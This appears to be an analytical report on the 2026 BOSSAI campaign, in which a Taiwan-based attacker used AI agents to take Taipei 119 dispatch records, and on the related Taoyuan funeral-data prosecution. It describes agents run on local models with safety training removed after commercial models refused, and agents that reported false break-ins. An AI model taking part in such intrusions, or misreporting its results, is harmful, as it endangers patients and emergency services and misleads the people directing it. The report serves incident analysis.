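# Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records in the BOSSAI Breach of 2026

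## Taiwan's 119 system, BOSSAI and the order of events

On 4 November 2026 the security company Acronis published *BOSSAI*, which reported that one person in Taiwan had used a set of AI agents called BOSSAI against hundreds of organisations. The data he took included emergency dispatch records covering seven districts of Taipei. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. A dispatch record is the entry an operator makes while handling a call to 119, Taiwan's emergency number for fire and ambulance services. It includes details such as the time, the place, the type of response and the status of the case. On 16 November the Ministry of Justice Investigation Bureau, which investigates serious crime in Taiwan, announced arrests in a case of its own, in which hackers had allegedly used a system also called BOSSAI to steal dispatch information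 for sale to funeral businesses.

The two accounts concern different fire services. The dispatch records in the Acronis report come from Taipei, while the Bureau's case concerns the systems of the National Fire Agency and of Taoyuan, a city west of the capital. Taiwan has no single 119 centre, so readers comparing the accounts need to know which agency keeps which records.

### From the call to the hospital

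A 119 call in Taipei goes to the command centre of the Taipei City Fire Department. Under the department's organisation rules (臺北市政府 [Taipei City Government], 2024), the centre is responsible for answering 119 calls, sending out and coordinating crews, and managing and maintaining the dispatch system. A separate section looks after the machine rooms, the communications network and information security, and another plans ambulance care and deals with health bodies. Several units therefore share responsibility for the data before any of it leaves the department.

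*救災搶時間，CMS先提醒* (鍾, 林 and colleagues, 2021) puts the department's workload at about 145,000 cases a year. *守護者* (徐, 鍾 and colleagues, 2024), a proposal from the command centre, reports that ambulance cases made up 94% of callouts in 2023 and fires 3%. Taipei's dispatch records are therefore mostly about people who fell ill or got hurt.

The clearest official list of what an operator enters comes from 監察院's *調查報告*, an investigation report by the Control Yuan, the branch of Taiwan's government that oversees officials and agencies. The fields are the caller, the caller's phone number, the address, a case summary and map coordinates, and the system passes them all to the crew. The list describes a dispatch system that the National Fire Agency developed for local use, and the fields on a Taipei operator's screen may differ, though probably not by much. 臺北市政府消防局's *聽語障人士 119 緊急報案服務宣導單*, a Taipei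 leaflet for people with hearing or speech impairments, lists the details they should text, which are their name, sex, age, full address down to the floor and what is wrong. Injured people should also give the colour of their clothes.

The operator also chooses which vehicles to send based on their current locations, and the department's 45 stations supply the crews. Since 2025, Taipei's operators have had a digital system with 13 standard procedures for emergencies such as acute chest pain and stroke, according to 三立新聞網's *北市消防局首創數位救護系統！縮短急救空窗期、報案起即啟動生命之鏈* (2026). They use it to guide callers through first aid until the ambulance arrives, and it gives hospitals more time to prepare.

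Out-of-hospital cardiac arrest (OHCA), when a person's heart stops before they reach hospital, is especially important in this affair. In a plan for urgent cases, 臺北市政府消防局 (2015), the Taipei City Fire Department, set out to have its dispatchers, who are nurses, recognise OHCA more often over the phone and talk callers through resuscitation. They have little time, because according to 徐 and colleagues the brain suffers damage after four minutes without oxygen and the damage becomes permanent after ten. A dispatcher may therefore record a case as OHCA during the call, well before a doctor sees the patient. Anyone else who can read that entry learns that a death is likely, which is the information funeral businesses allegedly paid for.

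When the crew reaches the patient, it starts a second kind of record, the patient care record. In *救急救難一站通推動計畫成果展示*, 蔣, 劉 and colleagues describe how this record was transmitted in a trial in the southern city of Kaohsiung. The crew fills in the record on a tablet. As the ambulance leaves the scene, a first set of patient data goes to an exchange platform, which converts it into the hospitals' format and alerts the receiving hospital. Vital signs follow every minute, and then the complete record. The hospital later sends back details of the patient's treatment and outcome, which the fire service can look up.

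A state research centre for disaster reduction built that platform. *緊急醫療到院前預警系統建置與落地應用* (劉, 蕭 and 張, 2025) describes the centre's work on a single national standard for such warnings. Crews used to pass on the details by phone or radio, which often gave hospitals only a vague picture. New Taipei, the city that surrounds Taipei, has its own system, which sends monitor readings and electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity) to partner hospitals as the crew takes them. According to the Acronis report, the attacker took dispatch records, while the Taipei platform that his agents found exposed held patient care data.

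Programs can pass on much of this information through APIs. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program request data from another. For example, an app can request a case, and the server sends back the details. Requests and replies have a fixed form, so a program can make thousands of requests without anyone typing. This is as useful to an intruder who can get the API to respond as it is to a hospital. The Taipei records came from the API of a city's 119 system, according to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026).

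Other bodies get less detailed notices, which presumably give the place and kind of incident but little about any patient. For fires, 臺北市政府's official flow chart, *臺北市火場警戒區劃定及警戒作業規範通報流程圖*, links 119 with the police on 110, the city's 1999 hotline and the power, gas and water utilities. The Fire Department has also worked with the city's transport department on roadside signs that warn drivers of approaching emergency vehicles, as 鍾 and colleagues described.

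A contractor that maintains a dispatch system may hold material from it on its own machines. According to *調查局偵破殯葬業者夥同駭客長期竊取消防局救護即時資訊案* (2025), a press release from the Investigation Bureau (法務部調查局) on an earlier Kaohsiung case, a hacker obtained a large amount of reference material from a maintenance contractor's test machine in 2022 and went on to collect case information from 21 cities and counties. The Hacker News reported that BOSSAI's targets also included a supplier of fire-dispatch technology.

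### Taipei, Taoyuan and the National Fire Agency

Taiwan's cities and counties run their own fire departments, which take 119 calls and send ambulances. *智慧 119服務*, by 桃園市政府消防局, describes Taoyuan's department as having 25 seats in its command centre and 8 more at its battalions, along with its own dispatch app and cloud system for ambulance work. A breach at Taoyuan is therefore not evidence of a breach at Taipei, or vice versa.

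The National Fire Agency, under the Ministry of the Interior, supervises these departments and also develops software for them. 監察院, the Control Yuan, criticised the Agency for giving its 119 dispatch system the lowest of three protection levels. The Agency answered that it takes no calls from the public, that local departments run the system, and that it receives case data only after a case closes. The Control Yuan rejected this defence because, in every place that has installed the system, operators use it to take calls, send crews and follow cases.

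Both statements can be true, because the Agency may receive its own copy late while a city's command centre handles the open case with the Agency's software. A news story about a break-in at "the National Fire Agency's system" could therefore mean a central store of closed cases or a locally run program that handles open ones. Kaohsiung's fire department, for instance, built and maintains the Agency's versions of the mobile dispatch app and the app for reporting emergencies to 119.

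Taipei's fire department is held to stricter security requirements than most in Taiwan. Public bodies are given a security grade from A, the highest, to E, and the Control Yuan found that the fire departments of Taipei and New Taipei were graded B and all other local ones C. Under the rules the Control Yuan applied, a B body must scan for weaknesses every year and assign two people to security full time, while a C body must scan every two years and assign one. But a department can hold a grade without carrying out all the duties that come with it. New Taipei had given its patient record system the highest protection level, and its staff still shared accounts for years.

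### BOSSAI

Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Taiwan operator used 12 AI agents in cyber attacks* that BOSSAI consisted of 12 AI agents, nine of them active in the period that Acronis examined. Some built and maintained the attacker's infrastructure, and others scanned for weak points, tried to break in or wrote reports. The operator passed information between the agents by hand, pasting one agent's output into another, although Acronis calls the arrangement a mesh. Commercial AI models mostly refused to help him attack, so he relied on locally run models with their safety training removed.

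The attacker aimed the agents at hundreds of organisations in at least 11 countries, including emergency services, banks, universities and military systems. The Hacker News reported that the agents collected data or got into systems at about ten of them, a few per cent at most. Lagonsin reports that the agents mistook failed tests for successes and produced more output than one person could manage, and that more than half of the serious findings from one of the tools were false. An agent's claim to have broken in somewhere is therefore weak evidence. Acronis had better evidence because it examined the attacker's server, which held more than 90,000 files, including his command history and victims' data as well as the agents' conversations.

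### The order of events

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Intrusions into fire service systems begin, as investigators allege |
| 2 September | Police in Taoyuan arrest a man on suspicion of defrauding bereaved families |
| 4 November | Acronis publishes its report on BOSSAI |
| 9 November | The Hacker News carries the story, and wider coverage follows |
| 10 to 13 November | Investigators search the homes of suspects |
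| 16 November | The authorities announce the case |

The April date comes from the criminal investigation. 張 (2026), in *駭客入侵消防救護系統！賣OHCA資訊協助殯葬業搶大體 桃園消防局：已調整安全機制*, took it from the Investigation Bureau's account, and 詹 (2026), in *非法殯葬業者勾結駭客 AI入侵消防系統截聽救護通訊*, reported the same month for Taiwan's public broadcaster. Both name the National Fire Agency and the Taoyuan City Fire Department as the victims, and neither mentions Taipei. Those intrusions therefore allegedly began in April, but the date applies to the Taipei theft only if the same people were behind both.

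The authorities give slightly different dates for the searches. The police account, in 報新聞's *駭入消防救護系統、截聽派遣無線電搶喪葬生意 中壢警溯源再逮4人2人羈押* (2026), puts them on 10 and 12 November, while the Bureau's puts them on 12 and 13 November. A joint team searched in batches, so each body may have counted only the searches it took part in. The police also describe more than two months of investigation, starting from the September arrest. Acronis published its report six days before the first searches, but the criminal case was already well under way, so the report cannot have prompted it.

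Cerrudo (2026), in *One Hacker Used 12 AI Agents to Target Taiwan's Emergency Services*, covered the Acronis findings for a security trade site on the day of publication, five days before The Hacker News. The public first heard of the breach in November, but it happened earlier. Acronis wrote on 4 November that its team had identified the campaign "in recent weeks", which gives a rough date for the discovery but not for the first intrusion. If the Taipei theft belongs to the activity that investigators trace back to April, the attacker could have had the city's records for as long as seven months before anyone outside the investigation read about the theft.

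## What was taken, exposed, accessed or only probed

The attacker may have had Taipei's dispatch records for months, but he sought much more. The Hacker News lists seven targets tied to Taiwan's emergency services. His agents copied data from one of them, and access to four others is unconfirmed.

In this section, *taken* means the attacker copied data out of the victim's system. *Accessed* means he got into a system, but there is no proof of what he copied. *Exposed* means unauthorized people could reach the data, whether or not anyone copied it. *Probed* means he scanned or attacked a system without confirmed entry.

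Each term requires different evidence. To show that an attacker took data, an investigator has to find the copy or a record of the transfer. A successful login is enough to show access. To show exposure, someone only has to open the page without logging in, even if no attacker ever did. More than one term can apply to the same system, so the table uses the one that best fits the evidence.

| Target | Result | What the agents reached or tried | What is unconfirmed |
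|---|---|---|---|
| Taipei's 119 dispatch system | Taken | Case records from seven districts, with incident times, response types, case status and street-level locations | How many records, and from when |
| Taipei fire department patient platform | Exposed | Patient data from 2018, including ECG readings and ambulance video, open without a login | Whether the attacker kept copies |
| Supplier of fire-dispatch technology | Accessed | A database with at least 18 tables | What the tables held, and whether he copied them |
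| Emergency management information system | Probed | A weakness that revealed an administrator's identity | Whether it led any further |
| National disaster-response centre | Probed | A scan that reported a critical flaw, which did not exist | Whether he tried anything else |
| National Fire Agency login portal | Probed | Repeated guesses at logins | Whether any guess worked |
| Fire department systems in five cities | Probed | Scans to identify the software | Which cities |

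### The dispatch records

The agents requested the dispatch records from the API of the city's 119 system. Lagonsin and The Hacker News both report that the agents copied the records out, and they list the same four fields. Lagonsin's article follows the Acronis report closely.

The four fields cover less than an operator enters. Neither article mentions names, phone numbers or case summaries among the Taipei data. But The Hacker News wrote that the records "include" the four fields, so there may be others. A street-level location is less precise than a full address, although in a short lane it may narrow a case down to a few buildings.

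The city may have designed the API to supply a reduced version of each record, for example to a map display or another agency. Some dispatch information in Taiwan has been public. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that the interior ministry and Kaohsiung's fire department cut back the data they made publicly available after the earlier Kaohsiung hack. It is not known whether Taipei was publishing any of the four fields, or whether its API required a login. If it required no login, the records were exposed as well as taken, and other people could have copied them before BOSSAI did. If some of the fields were already public, the attacker gained less than the word "stolen" suggests.

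The Hacker News describes the data as case records, "not live ambulance tracking". That rules out a map of moving vehicles but doesn't establish how recent the records were. The status field may well separate open cases from closed ones, and a program that repeats the same request every minute would pick up new cases soon after an operator entered them. Neither The Hacker News nor Lagonsin describes the attacker doing this in Taipei.

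The Kaohsiung case involved a live feed. According to the Taipei Times, the hacker's server collected call times, dispatched teams, incident details, locations and GPS coordinates, and he later expanded it to receive incidents in real time from most of Taiwan. 報新聞 reported that investigators in this year's criminal case also allege the theft of live dispatch information, but from other fire services. For Taipei, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that the attacker held case records.

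### The patient platform

The Taipei fire department's patient platform held more sensitive material than the dispatch system did. It showed patients' vital signs, ECG readings and ambulance video, according to Lagonsin, and anyone who found the platform could view them. The data dates from 2018, so the platform may have been a trial or a retired system that nobody shut down, but this is a guess.

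It is unclear whether the attacker copied any of these records, because Acronis gives two different answers. In its report's summary, Acronis writes that breaches at universities and emergency services providers resulted in "confirmed data exfiltration of medical data and PII", meaning that medical data and personally identifiable information were copied out of the systems. But in its detailed account of the patient platform, Acronis claims only that the records were exposed, as The Hacker News pointed out.

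Lagonsin's article has the same split. Near the top, Lagonsin counts emergency patient care records among the stolen data, which goes further than Acronis's own summary. Further down, the article describes the patient platform's data as exposed and the dispatch records as "extracted".

The attacker may have copied patient files in bulk without the detailed account mentioning it. ECG traces, videos or patient records on his server would prove this, as would commands in his history that downloaded them. Acronis had the server, so it was well placed to check. If it found patient files there, it is odd that the passage on the platform does not mention them, since they would be among the most serious findings in the report.

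"Medical data" in the summary may instead refer to the dispatch records. Nearly all callouts in Taipei are ambulance cases, so most of the stolen records concern somebody's illness or injury, and the student information taken from Thai universities would account for at least some of the personal data. Acronis's sentence would then be accurate, if loosely worded, even if the attacker copied nothing from the patient platform. "Medical data" is a fair description if the response types in the records name conditions such as a suspected cardiac arrest, but an exaggeration if they only distinguish ambulance calls from fires.

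He may also have copied a small amount of data. When a program opens a web page, the server sends it the contents, so an agent that looked at a patient's record received that record and may have kept the details in its conversation log. The agents could have learned what the platform held from menus and file names alone, or they could have opened some records. If the logs contain even a few patients' details, those details would count as exposed and, on a strict definition, exfiltrated. An investigator could settle this by searching the logs for patient details and counting them.

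Showing that the platform was exposed takes much less evidence, but exposure alone doesn't show whether anyone copied the data. To rule out copying, the fire department would need records of every visit while the platform was open. Those would be in the department's own logs, if it kept any, not on the attacker's server. Even finding no patient files on his server would leave some doubt, because Lagonsin reported that he also used a fleet of rented virtual servers, and he could have stored files on any of them.

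Acronis's summary lists universities, emergency services, medical data and personal data in a single sentence, without matching each kind of data to a victim. The passage on the platform deserves more weight, on balance, because it covers one system and makes a narrower claim about it. "Exposed" is the better-supported description, and copying is possible but unproven. Even if nothing was copied, the platform would have shown the same patient data to any other visitor.

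### The supplier and the failed attempts

The agents logged in to the database of a fire-dispatch technology supplier with default login details that the company had apparently never changed. They could see at least 18 tables. They also tried to plant a program that would have let the attacker control the server remotely, but failed.

The number of tables is a poor measure of the damage. A table can hold a dozen settings or millions of rows, and a supplier's database might contain its customers' incidents, invented test cases or just its own staff accounts. Database administration panels usually let a user read and export the contents, so copying the tables would have taken little extra effort, but there is no evidence of what the attacker did once he was in.

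The supplier that BOSSAI reached has had less attention than the Taipei records but may matter more, because one supplier can hold data from several fire services. Neither The Hacker News nor Lagonsin names the supplier or lists its customers. The Kaohsiung hacker also used a contractor's machine.

The four targets in the "probed" group range from a near miss to a false alarm. The agents found a weakness in the public code of the emergency management information system's site that revealed an administrator's identity. Strictly speaking, the identity was exposed, and an intruder could use it in a further attack, but The Hacker News lists no confirmed compromise of the system itself. The agents also tried to guess logins for a single sign-on portal at the National Fire Agency. One login opens several systems, so a correct guess could have led to a lot of damage.

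The activity in the five cities was much milder. The agents scanned fire department systems to identify their software, which attackers do to look up known weaknesses. At the disaster-response centre, the agents' scanning tool falsely reported a critical flaw that would have let an outsider run commands on the server.

"No confirmed access" describes the researchers' findings and does not prove that a system stayed secure. According to 報新聞, police allege that hackers got into the National Fire Agency's systems. That may have happened by another route or through other people.

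Most of BOSSAI's targets elsewhere also belong in the "probed" group. Reyes (2026), in *Lone attacker's AI agents pulled Taipei dispatch records*, reports that the agents attacked about 15 other organisations without a confirmed break-in. In at least eight countries, they had only scanned or queued targets. The rest of the 11 countries in the headlines are Taiwan, Thailand and Mexico, where the agents obtained data or got into systems.

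### How good the evidence is

Everything publicly known about the Taipei theft comes from Acronis's examination of one attacker's server. The Hacker News and Lagonsin repeat Acronis's findings, and Reyes repeats The Hacker News, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Reyes's article opens with the word "Confirmed" but rates confidence in its own analysis as moderate because it relies on a single secondary report.

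The server is unusually good evidence because it let Acronis compare what the agents reported with the commands the attacker ran and the data that arrived. Investigators who start from a victim's system often have only the traces the intruder left there. Acronis researchers also watched the operation for 12 days, according to Reyes. For earlier events, they presumably relied on what the attacker had kept.

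Of the roughly 90,000 files on the server, the agents' own reports of break-ins are the weakest evidence. The command history is better, but it shows what the attacker tried and not always whether it worked. Data from a victim's system is the strongest, since a failed attack does not normally produce any. The claim that he took dispatch records rests on such data, so it is better supported than most of what the agents reported.

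The dispatch data still needs checking, because language models can make up plausible records and a fake dispatch case would need little more than a time, a street name and a status. Fabrication is unlikely here because an API's replies have a fixed format that a researcher would recognise. Comparing the records with real incidents would rule it out, but neither The Hacker News nor Lagonsin mentions such a comparison.

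Having someone's data also does not prove a break-in. The attacker's files included a directory of about 206,800 home phone records from Mexico, with names and addresses. According to Reyes, the attacker built it from government statistics, postal code lists and data from the telecom authority, apparently without hacking anyone. The Taipei records did come from a 119 system, but it is unclear how much hacking he needed to get them.

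The agents' mistakes mostly made the campaign look more successful than it was. Their false alarms are a good reason to distrust an alarming scan result for a system that nobody is known to have entered, but they give little reason to doubt the breach of the dispatch records, from which the agents obtained data.

Acronis found that the agents also passed over potentially lucrative targets because the attacker had told them not to bother him. One was a Honduran military base that they judged out of scope. An agent could likewise have opened something valuable in Taiwan and failed to report it.

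Acronis also has a commercial interest here, because it sells security products and a story about one man attacking 11 countries with AI is good publicity. But it reports at length on how often the agents failed, which makes the story less impressive and its account somewhat more credible.

### What nobody has reported

The biggest gap is the number of Taipei dispatch records, which neither Lagonsin nor The Hacker News gives. Acronis evidently counted what the attacker had from other places. Lagonsin reports 2,563 rows in an administrator table from one Thai university, and roughly 124,000 records the attacker scraped from a directory site in addition to his main Mexican collection.

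The seven districts are a rough clue to the number of calls in the records. Taipei has 12 districts, and its fire department handles about 145,000 cases a year, or roughly 400 a day. If calls came evenly from all 12 districts, ten calls picked at random would have about a 42% chance of missing any given district, so they would cover about seven on average. Thirty calls would cover about 11, and a full day's calls would almost certainly cover all 12.

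If the attacker's records cover only seven districts, he either had very few records or had a set that was limited in some way, perhaps because the agents asked for particular districts. A handful of records would fit a snapshot of the cases open at one moment. A set chosen by district could run to about 85,000 records for each year it covers. Nothing published so far shows which is closer to the truth, and the number of districts alone doesn't indicate how many records he had.

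The dates of the recorded incidents and of the theft are also missing, as are the names of the districts. Without these details, someone who called an ambulance in Taipei cannot tell whether the attacker has a record of the call. For the patient platform, neither article gives the number of patients or how long the data had been open.

It is also unknown whether the attacker passed the Taipei records on. Acronis presumes that he wanted to make money but found no clear affiliation or goal beyond breaking into as many organisations as possible. Neither The Hacker News nor Lagonsin mentions a buyer. According to 張, the sales that the Investigation Bureau alleges were of data from other fire services.

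The Hacker News also noted that the Acronis report does not say whether anyone told the affected organisations or Taiwan's authorities, or whether the exposed data can still be reached. If the patient platform was still open on 4 November, other intruders could learn about it from the report.

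## The criminal case and whether it concerns the same attacker

The criminal case started with a heated argument over a funeral in Taoyuan between a bereaved family and a funeral operator surnamed Su, 詹 reported. The police who responded searched Su, found a vape cartridge of etomidate, an anaesthetic that Taiwan treats as an illegal drug, and arrested him. 報新聞, which carried the police account, dates the arrest to 2 September. Su allegedly used the name of a funeral company with no legal registration and told families that a public body had sent him to help. Police suspect him of charging high fees and then not providing the services.

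The police then tried to find out how Su had learned of the deaths. The local precinct, under the direction of a Taoyuan prosecutor, formed a joint team with the Investigation Bureau's cybersecurity unit and Taoyuan office. The team compared records of abnormal connections to fire service systems with traces of internet use and other digital evidence.

This led them to three men with IT backgrounds, surnamed Chang, Lin and Li. Investigators suspect the three of working with Su since April to break into systems of the National Fire Agency and the Taoyuan City Fire Department. They allegedly took information including the time, place and type of ongoing emergencies. Investigators also suspect Su of buying radios that could pick up fire service channels from a second-hand dealer surnamed Yang.

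The team searched homes in Taoyuan, in the southern city of Kaohsiung and in Hualien on the east coast. They arrested Chang, Lin, Li and Yang, called in two witnesses and seized computers, phones, tablets and notebooks. The police list searches on 10 and 12 November, while the Bureau lists them on 12 and 13 November. The Bureau's account, as 張 reported it, covers the three alleged hackers and people connected with them but not Yang, the radio dealer, so he may have been the target of the 10 November search. The police may have left out 13 November because they had made all four arrests by then.

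### The suspects and the suspected offences

| Suspect | Alleged part in the case | Status reported on 16 November |
|---|---|---|
| Su | Funeral operator who used the dispatch information | In detention, according to 詹 |
| Chang | One of three hackers | In detention |
| Lin | One of three hackers | In detention |
| Li | One of three hackers | Out on bail of NT$137,000 |
| Yang | Dealer who sold the radios | Court refused to detain him |

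News reports disagree on whether two or three people are in detention, mainly because some leave out Su. 台灣大紀元's *駭客竊資售殯葬業者 兩駭客遭羈押* (2026) and the police account both give two, counting alleged hackers or people arrested in November. 詹 quotes a spokesperson for the Taoyuan prosecutors as saying the court had approved detention for three people, and names them as Su, Chang and Lin.

Another possible explanation is that someone confused three detention requests with three detentions. Prosecutors asked the court to detain three of the four men arrested in November (Chang, Lin and Yang), and it refused in Yang's case. But 詹 names Su, so the simpler reading is that Su is the third detainee. None of the reports gives the date of Su's detention order.

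The police sent the case to prosecutors on suspicion of offences under the Telecommunications Act, the Personal Data Protection Act and the computer crime provisions of the Criminal Code. The suspected telecommunications offence presumably concerns the radios. Su also faces the earlier allegations of fraud and a drug offence.

To order detention before trial, a Taiwanese judge has to find strong suspicion and a further reason, such as a risk that the suspect will flee or tamper with evidence. The court evidently found both for Chang and Lin, but their detention orders don't establish guilt. Its refusal to detain Yang could mean that it found the evidence weaker or that it saw no such risk.

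Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026) described the case on 17 November as still under investigation, with no convictions. None of the reports from that week mentions an indictment. Taiwanese law allows two months of detention during an investigation, with one two-month extension. If Chang and Lin stay in custody, prosecutors have until about mid-March 2027 to indict them. An indictment would probably set out who did what, which the police and the Bureau have so far described only in outline.

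It is unclear whether Su was the hackers' partner or one of several customers. The police describe him as working with them, while the Bureau describes a group that sold information to funeral businesses in general. Both accounts may be right, but neither names another buyer.

### The case for a single BOSSAI

These suspects could be responsible for the Taipei theft only if the Bureau and Acronis are describing the same system, at least one of the suspects ran it, and he was running it when the agents copied the city's records. The evidence is weaker for each successive condition. Radar Digital treats the two BOSSAIs as one system but warns that the Acronis findings do not prove that the three suspects took part in every episode.

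The name BOSSAI is the most obvious link. Two unrelated groups in Taiwan are very unlikely to have attacked fire services with AI agents in the same year and given their systems the same name. But Acronis published the name 12 days before the Bureau used it, so the Bureau may have got it from Acronis.

How much the name matters depends on why the Bureau used it. If investigators found it on a suspect's computer, it is strong evidence that the attacker is the same. If they took it from Acronis because technical details matched, the link is still good, but the evidence for it is those unpublished details. The link would be weakest if an official had read about AI agents attacking Taiwan's emergency services and assumed this was the same case. That seems unlikely, since the Bureau's own cybersecurity unit worked on the case and the Bureau alleges that the suspects built the system. Still, the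 police account in 報新聞 does not use the name, and 詹 refers only to AI agents, so the Bureau's statement is the only source that applies the name to this case.

The reported alias has the same problem. According to 三立新聞網's *總是快一步！無照殯葬勾駭客集團* (2026), the hackers called themselves "bossjy". If one of the suspects used that alias before November, it would help explain how BOSSAI got its name. But "boss" is a common online name, and 三立新聞網 does not explain where the alias came from. If the alias also appears in the files on the attacker's server, it could tie a suspect to that server, or it may have reached the press through Acronis's research. Investigators would need to show that a suspect used it on his own account.

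The two descriptions of the technology are also consistent. The Bureau alleges that the suspects used several AI agents and routed their attacks through rented virtual servers abroad. Acronis also found several agents and multiple rented servers. This is weaker evidence than the name, because attackers routinely rent servers and Acronis calls AI-assisted attacks increasingly common.

The match with Hualien is better evidence that one of the suspects was the operator. The Hacker News reported that Acronis was highly confident the attacker lived in Hualien City, and the Bureau's team searched at least one home in Hualien. The surrounding county has about 1.4% of Taiwan's population. If the suspects had nothing to do with the Acronis attacker, and their homes were spread across Taiwan in line with population, there would be about a 4% chance that at least one of the three lived in the county.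 The chance that at least one of the eight addresses searched was there would be about 11%. The match is therefore informative but not conclusive, and these figures are rough because friends and relatives often live near each other.

Investigators would also have found it harder to take the location from published reports than to take a name. The Hacker News published the location on 9 November, three days before the Bureau's first searches, so they could have read it there. But they needed a particular person or address to search a home, and the name of a city would not have given them one. The police say they had by then spent two months following connection records. The match is weaker because the reports do not say whose home in Hualien the team searched, and it may have belonged to someone other than the three alleged hackers.

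The shared interest in emergency services is weaker evidence of a single attacker than it first appears. The hacker in the earlier Kaohsiung case, a man surnamed Pan according to Focus Taiwan's *Hacker detained for selling emergency response data to funeral firms* (2025), allegedly sold the same kind of information. Dispatch information already had a market, so two separate groups could easily have chosen the same kind of target. The National Fire Agency is a slightly closer link, because Acronis found attempts to guess logins there and the Bureau names it as a victim.

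The similar data fields are very weak evidence that the same attacker was involved. The time, place and type of case appear in both accounts, but almost any dispatch system has to hold these details, and the Kaohsiung hacker allegedly collected much the same ones. Unconnected attackers who broke into two 119 systems would therefore end up with similar data.

The Bureau and Acronis are probably describing the same system. The main evidence is the combination of the name and Hualien. It is somewhat less likely that one of the three suspects is the person Acronis studied, since that also depends on the Bureau having arrested the right people. The link to the Taipei theft is weaker still, because no official quoted in the November reports accuses anyone of it.

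### Where the accounts conflict

#### One attacker or three

Acronis was highly confident that a single person was responsible, while the Bureau alleges that three hackers set up BOSSAI. This is the most direct conflict between the two accounts, but both could be largely right. One man may have run the agents while the others rented servers, wrote software to display the data or dealt with buyers. Most of that work would leave few traces on the server Acronis examined.

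Acronis could also be wrong about the number of attackers. The copying by hand between agents shows that a person was passing material between them, but not that it was always the same person. If three people shared one account, their commands would all appear in one history. The researchers may have had better reasons for their confidence, such as consistent working hours or a single name that appeared throughout the files.

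The Bureau may have described a joint offence without saying what each suspect did. Records of who logged in to the server, from where and when, would help settle this, especially alongside messages between the suspects on the seized phones. If two of them gave the agents orders, Acronis miscounted, but it could still have found the right system.

#### No mention of Taipei

The Bureau names only the National Fire Agency and Taoyuan's fire department as victims, although Acronis's most serious finding concerns Taipei. If the suspects did take records from Taipei, it is odd that nobody mentioned it when announcing the arrests.

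The way the case developed may explain this. It began with a Taoyuan funeral operator and a Taoyuan prosecutor is directing it, so investigators had good reason to start with the systems that covered Su's area. They seized the computers only days before the announcement and may not have finished examining them. Taipei's fire department may also not have known about the theft in time to file a complaint. But Acronis had published its findings about Taipei nearly two weeks earlier, and a prosecutor who already believed the cases were connected could have said so.

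Finding case records from seven Taipei districts on a suspect's computer would be very strong evidence of a link. Without those records, investigators could check the dispatch system's logs for connections from the suspects' servers.

#### The National Fire Agency's systems

Acronis found only attempts to guess logins at the Agency's portal, while investigators allege that the suspects got into the Agency's systems. These claims conflict only if they concern the same entry point and period, and there is no sign that they do.

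The suspects could have used another route, such as a local fire department that runs the Agency's software. They could have got in during April, months before the researchers found the server, and left no record on it. The guessing may also have eventually worked, with the proof stored elsewhere. The Agency's login records should show which accounts the intruders used and when. If those records show that someone else had been inside since April through an unrelated weakness, that would count against the theory of a single operation.

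#### Case records or live information

Acronis found case records from Taipei, while the police and 詹 describe live dispatch information from the other two fire services. Both accounts can be true, since an attacker might receive a continuous feed from one city and copy a batch of records from another.

Researchers could check this by comparing the time of each emergency with the time its record reached the attacker's server. Gaps of a minute or two across many cases would mean he was following emergencies as they happened. If the gaps were weeks long, the Taipei records would have been of little use to a funeral business, and the theft would look more like collecting for its own sake.

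#### Motive and timing

A man supplying Taiwanese funeral businesses had no obvious reason to attack universities in Thailand or collect home phone records in Mexico. Acronis presumes he wanted money, yet its introduction describes "persistent espionage campaigns". Lagonsin reports that the researchers found no clear political or ideological motive. If he wanted money, dispatch information may have been one of several products, or the only one that found a buyer. Payment records could show whether he had other customers.

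The timing is also a little awkward, because the server was probably still in use well after Su's arrest. Acronis discovered the campaign only weeks before its November report. If Su was the main customer, his suppliers continued for weeks without him, apparently on the same server. They may not have known about the arrest, or they may have had other buyers. The operator may also have been someone else who had never heard of Su. The dates of the last commands on the server would show how long the operator continued, and any contact between Su and the suspects after his arrest would show what they knew.

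### The most useful check

Acronis's report lists indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack such as network addresses and the fingerprints of malicious files. Security companies publish them so that other organisations can look for the same attacker in their own logs. The joint team already had records of abnormal connections to the fire service systems. If those connections came from BOSSAI's servers on dates when the attacker was renting them, that would nearly prove that the two accounts describe the same operation. The dates matter because hosting companies reassign addresses to new customers.

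A match between the attacker's server and a suspect's own computer, such as the same login keys or private files, would be even stronger evidence. Failing to find a match would prove much less, because anyone who read the Acronis report on the day it came out had eight days to delete files before the Bureau's first searches.

Acronis and the Bureau would have to share evidence to make this comparison, and neither has said publicly whether they have done so. Taipei's fire department could do part of the check itself by searching its logs for the addresses in the report. The search would give the city a list of connections to hand to the prosecutors in Taoyuan, though it would not identify the person who made them.

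## What dispatch records reveal about people

The Taipei dispatch records give a time, a response type, a case status and a street-level location but, as far as anyone has reported, no names. They are still personal data if someone can work out whom they concern, a process researchers call re-identification. This may be easy for a neighbour but very hard for a stranger.

### The legal definition

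Taiwan's Personal Data Protection Act lists many kinds of personal data, including names, identity card numbers, medical records and contact details. It also covers any other data that can identify a person directly or indirectly. Under the *Enforcement Rules of the Personal Information Protection Act* (2016), data identify someone indirectly if the body holding them cannot tell who the person is from the data alone, but could by combining them with other information.

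In a ruling on data from care homes, the office preparing Taiwan's new data protection commission held that data remain personal as long as some method could objectively trace them back to a person, however difficult that would be (個人資料保護委員會籌備處, 2025). The office took this test from a 2022 Constitutional Court judgment, and a draft revision of the Enforcement Rules would align them with the same judgment.

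The office has since applied the test to a 119 system. The fire department of Pingtung, a county in the far south, wanted to send the live positions of its ambulances to the police so that the ambulances could get priority at traffic lights. It asked whether the positions were still personal data after it had cut them to the minimum. 個人資料保護委員會籌備處 (2026) repeated the test and allowed the sharing under an exception for protecting people from danger to life. Only personal data need an exception, so the ruling suggests that even an ambulance's position can be personal data. Taipei's dispatch records contain more about the patient, so they are very probably personal data.

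It is less clear whether the records are also medical data. The Enforcement Rules tie medical data to examination or treatment by medical staff, and a dispatcher's guess over the phone may not qualify, even though Taipei's dispatchers are nurses. The Pingtung ruling used an exception that doesn't apply to medical data, so the office apparently saw ambulance positions as ordinary personal data. If the records are medical data, the Act bans anyone from collecting, processing or using them except in six situations. A fire department can rely on the exception for public bodies that need the data for their legal duties and protect them properly.

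An intruder who unlawfully collects either kind of data for gain, and in a way that could harm others, faces up to five years in prison. The distinction matters more to fire departments, which may share ordinary personal data on more grounds.

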